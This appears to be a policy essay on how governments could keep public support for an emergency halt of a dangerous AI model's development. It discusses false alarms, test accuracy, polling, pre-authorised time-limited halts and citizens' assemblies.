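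**A false alarm.** In the fourth month, the evaluators discover that the test was faulty. The companies say they lost half a year to a mistake, and newspapers report that Chinese competitors have caught up. This would be damaging because most Americans think their country has to develop AI faster than China, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). If the evaluators belong to a new agency, they will have no record of good decisions to offset this one. People may then not believe their next warning, even if it is right.

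The halt could still have been reasonable. Suppose 20 in every 100 such models are dangerous, and the test flags nine in ten dangerous models and one in ten safe ones. It will flag 18 dangerous models and 8 safe ones, so a flagged model has a 69 per cent chance of being dangerous, and nearly a third of halts based on the test would be false alarms. If officials said so at the start, they would probably lose less support after a false alarm, as Eleonore Batteux's vaccine experiment suggests.

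Suppose that in the third month of an American halt, a company in a country without one releases a similar model, which shuts down several hospitals. The halt looks like a success and support for it jumps, but that support may fade within months, as the surge in support for Austria's government did during the pandemic. The US government could use that time to ask Congress for a permanent law with clear limits. If it instead repeatedly extends the halt by decree, as some governors did with emergency orders in 2020 and 2021, it could lose the support it gained.

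If a halt gives developers time to fix a dangerous AI model, no disaster occurs to show that the halt was needed. *Crisis Government's Legitimacy Paradox* (Slate, 2023) argues that existing theories justify emergency government by an actual emergency, but a government that acts early enough prevents anyone from seeing one. Similarly, companies and governments spent heavily on repairs for the year 2000 computer bug, very little went wrong, and many people concluded that the danger had been a hoax.

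When a government prevents a disaster out of public view, the public can't tell the success from a false alarm that nobody has discovered. Six quiet months are equally likely in both cases, so someone who put the danger at 69 per cent beforehand should still put it at 69 per cent afterwards. A government that prevents three real disasters this way may seem to have raised three false alarms.

Gathering better evidence before the halt would help more. If a second, independent test with the same accuracy also flags the model, the chance that it is dangerous rises to 95 per cent. Publishing both results would let outsiders check them. If the details might help someone build a dangerous model, judges or legislators from both parties could examine the evidence in private instead. Neither approach will persuade people who believe the evaluators would have raised the alarm whatever they found.

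### Waiting can cost support too

A government that avoids emergency action to protect its reputation might lose support anyway. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 57 per cent of voters said the Trump administration wasn't taking AI risks seriously enough, and 54 per cent said the same of Congress. In Quinnipiac's poll, 30 per cent of adults wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and another 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. In France, the belief that the government was doing too little may have limited the rise in its public support in 2020.

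*The Closing Window* (2026) adds a technical reason not to wait. Once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to control the hardware that could run it, which is much harder than preventing its training. Early restrictions would bind a few companies, while later ones might also affect universities, hospitals and people with powerful computers at home. A government that waited could therefore need far more public cooperation than one that acted early.

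The polls don't prove that people would accept a halt once it made them worse off. CBS News found that very few Americans wanted to stop AI completely, and people can support slower development without expecting to lose anything by it. Data centre construction is also boosting the American economy, according to The Straits Times, so a halt could put people out of work well beyond the AI companies.

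Governments could reduce both risks by preparing before an emergency. Chatham House recommends drafting "off-the-shelf" treaties and agreements, so that officials don't have to negotiate from scratch in a crisis. A national legislature could also authorise in advance a halt that ends after 60 days unless legislators vote to continue it. Experts could then act at once, but elected politicians would have to take responsibility for a long halt.

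### Can citizens' assemblies help?

In a citizens' assembly, randomly chosen people hear from experts, discuss a question and make recommendations. Belgium held one on AI in early 2024, when 60 people met over three weekends to discuss what the EU should do about it. In two English citizens' juries in 2019, 36 people spent five days considering whether AI systems should explain their decisions if doing so made the systems less accurate. They preferred accuracy for medical decisions, but for hiring and criminal justice they valued explanations at least as much.

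The juries show that ordinary people can handle such trade-offs and distinguish between uses of AI, but not that the rest of the public would accept the results. Lisa van Dijk and Jonas Lefevere (2023) tested this in an experiment with 3,102 Belgians, though not about an AI emergency. Compared with a decision by elected politicians alone, consulting a citizens' assembly tended to increase political support if the government adopted all its recommendations, but to reduce it if the government ignored them.

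An assembly would therefore be most useful before an emergency, on questions the government is willing to let it influence. It could recommend how strong the evidence should be before a halt, or who should compensate workers who lose their jobs. It would be a poor judge of whether a particular model can break into a hospital's computers. If ministers have already decided to reject any limit on AI companies, they would probably do better not to hold an assembly.
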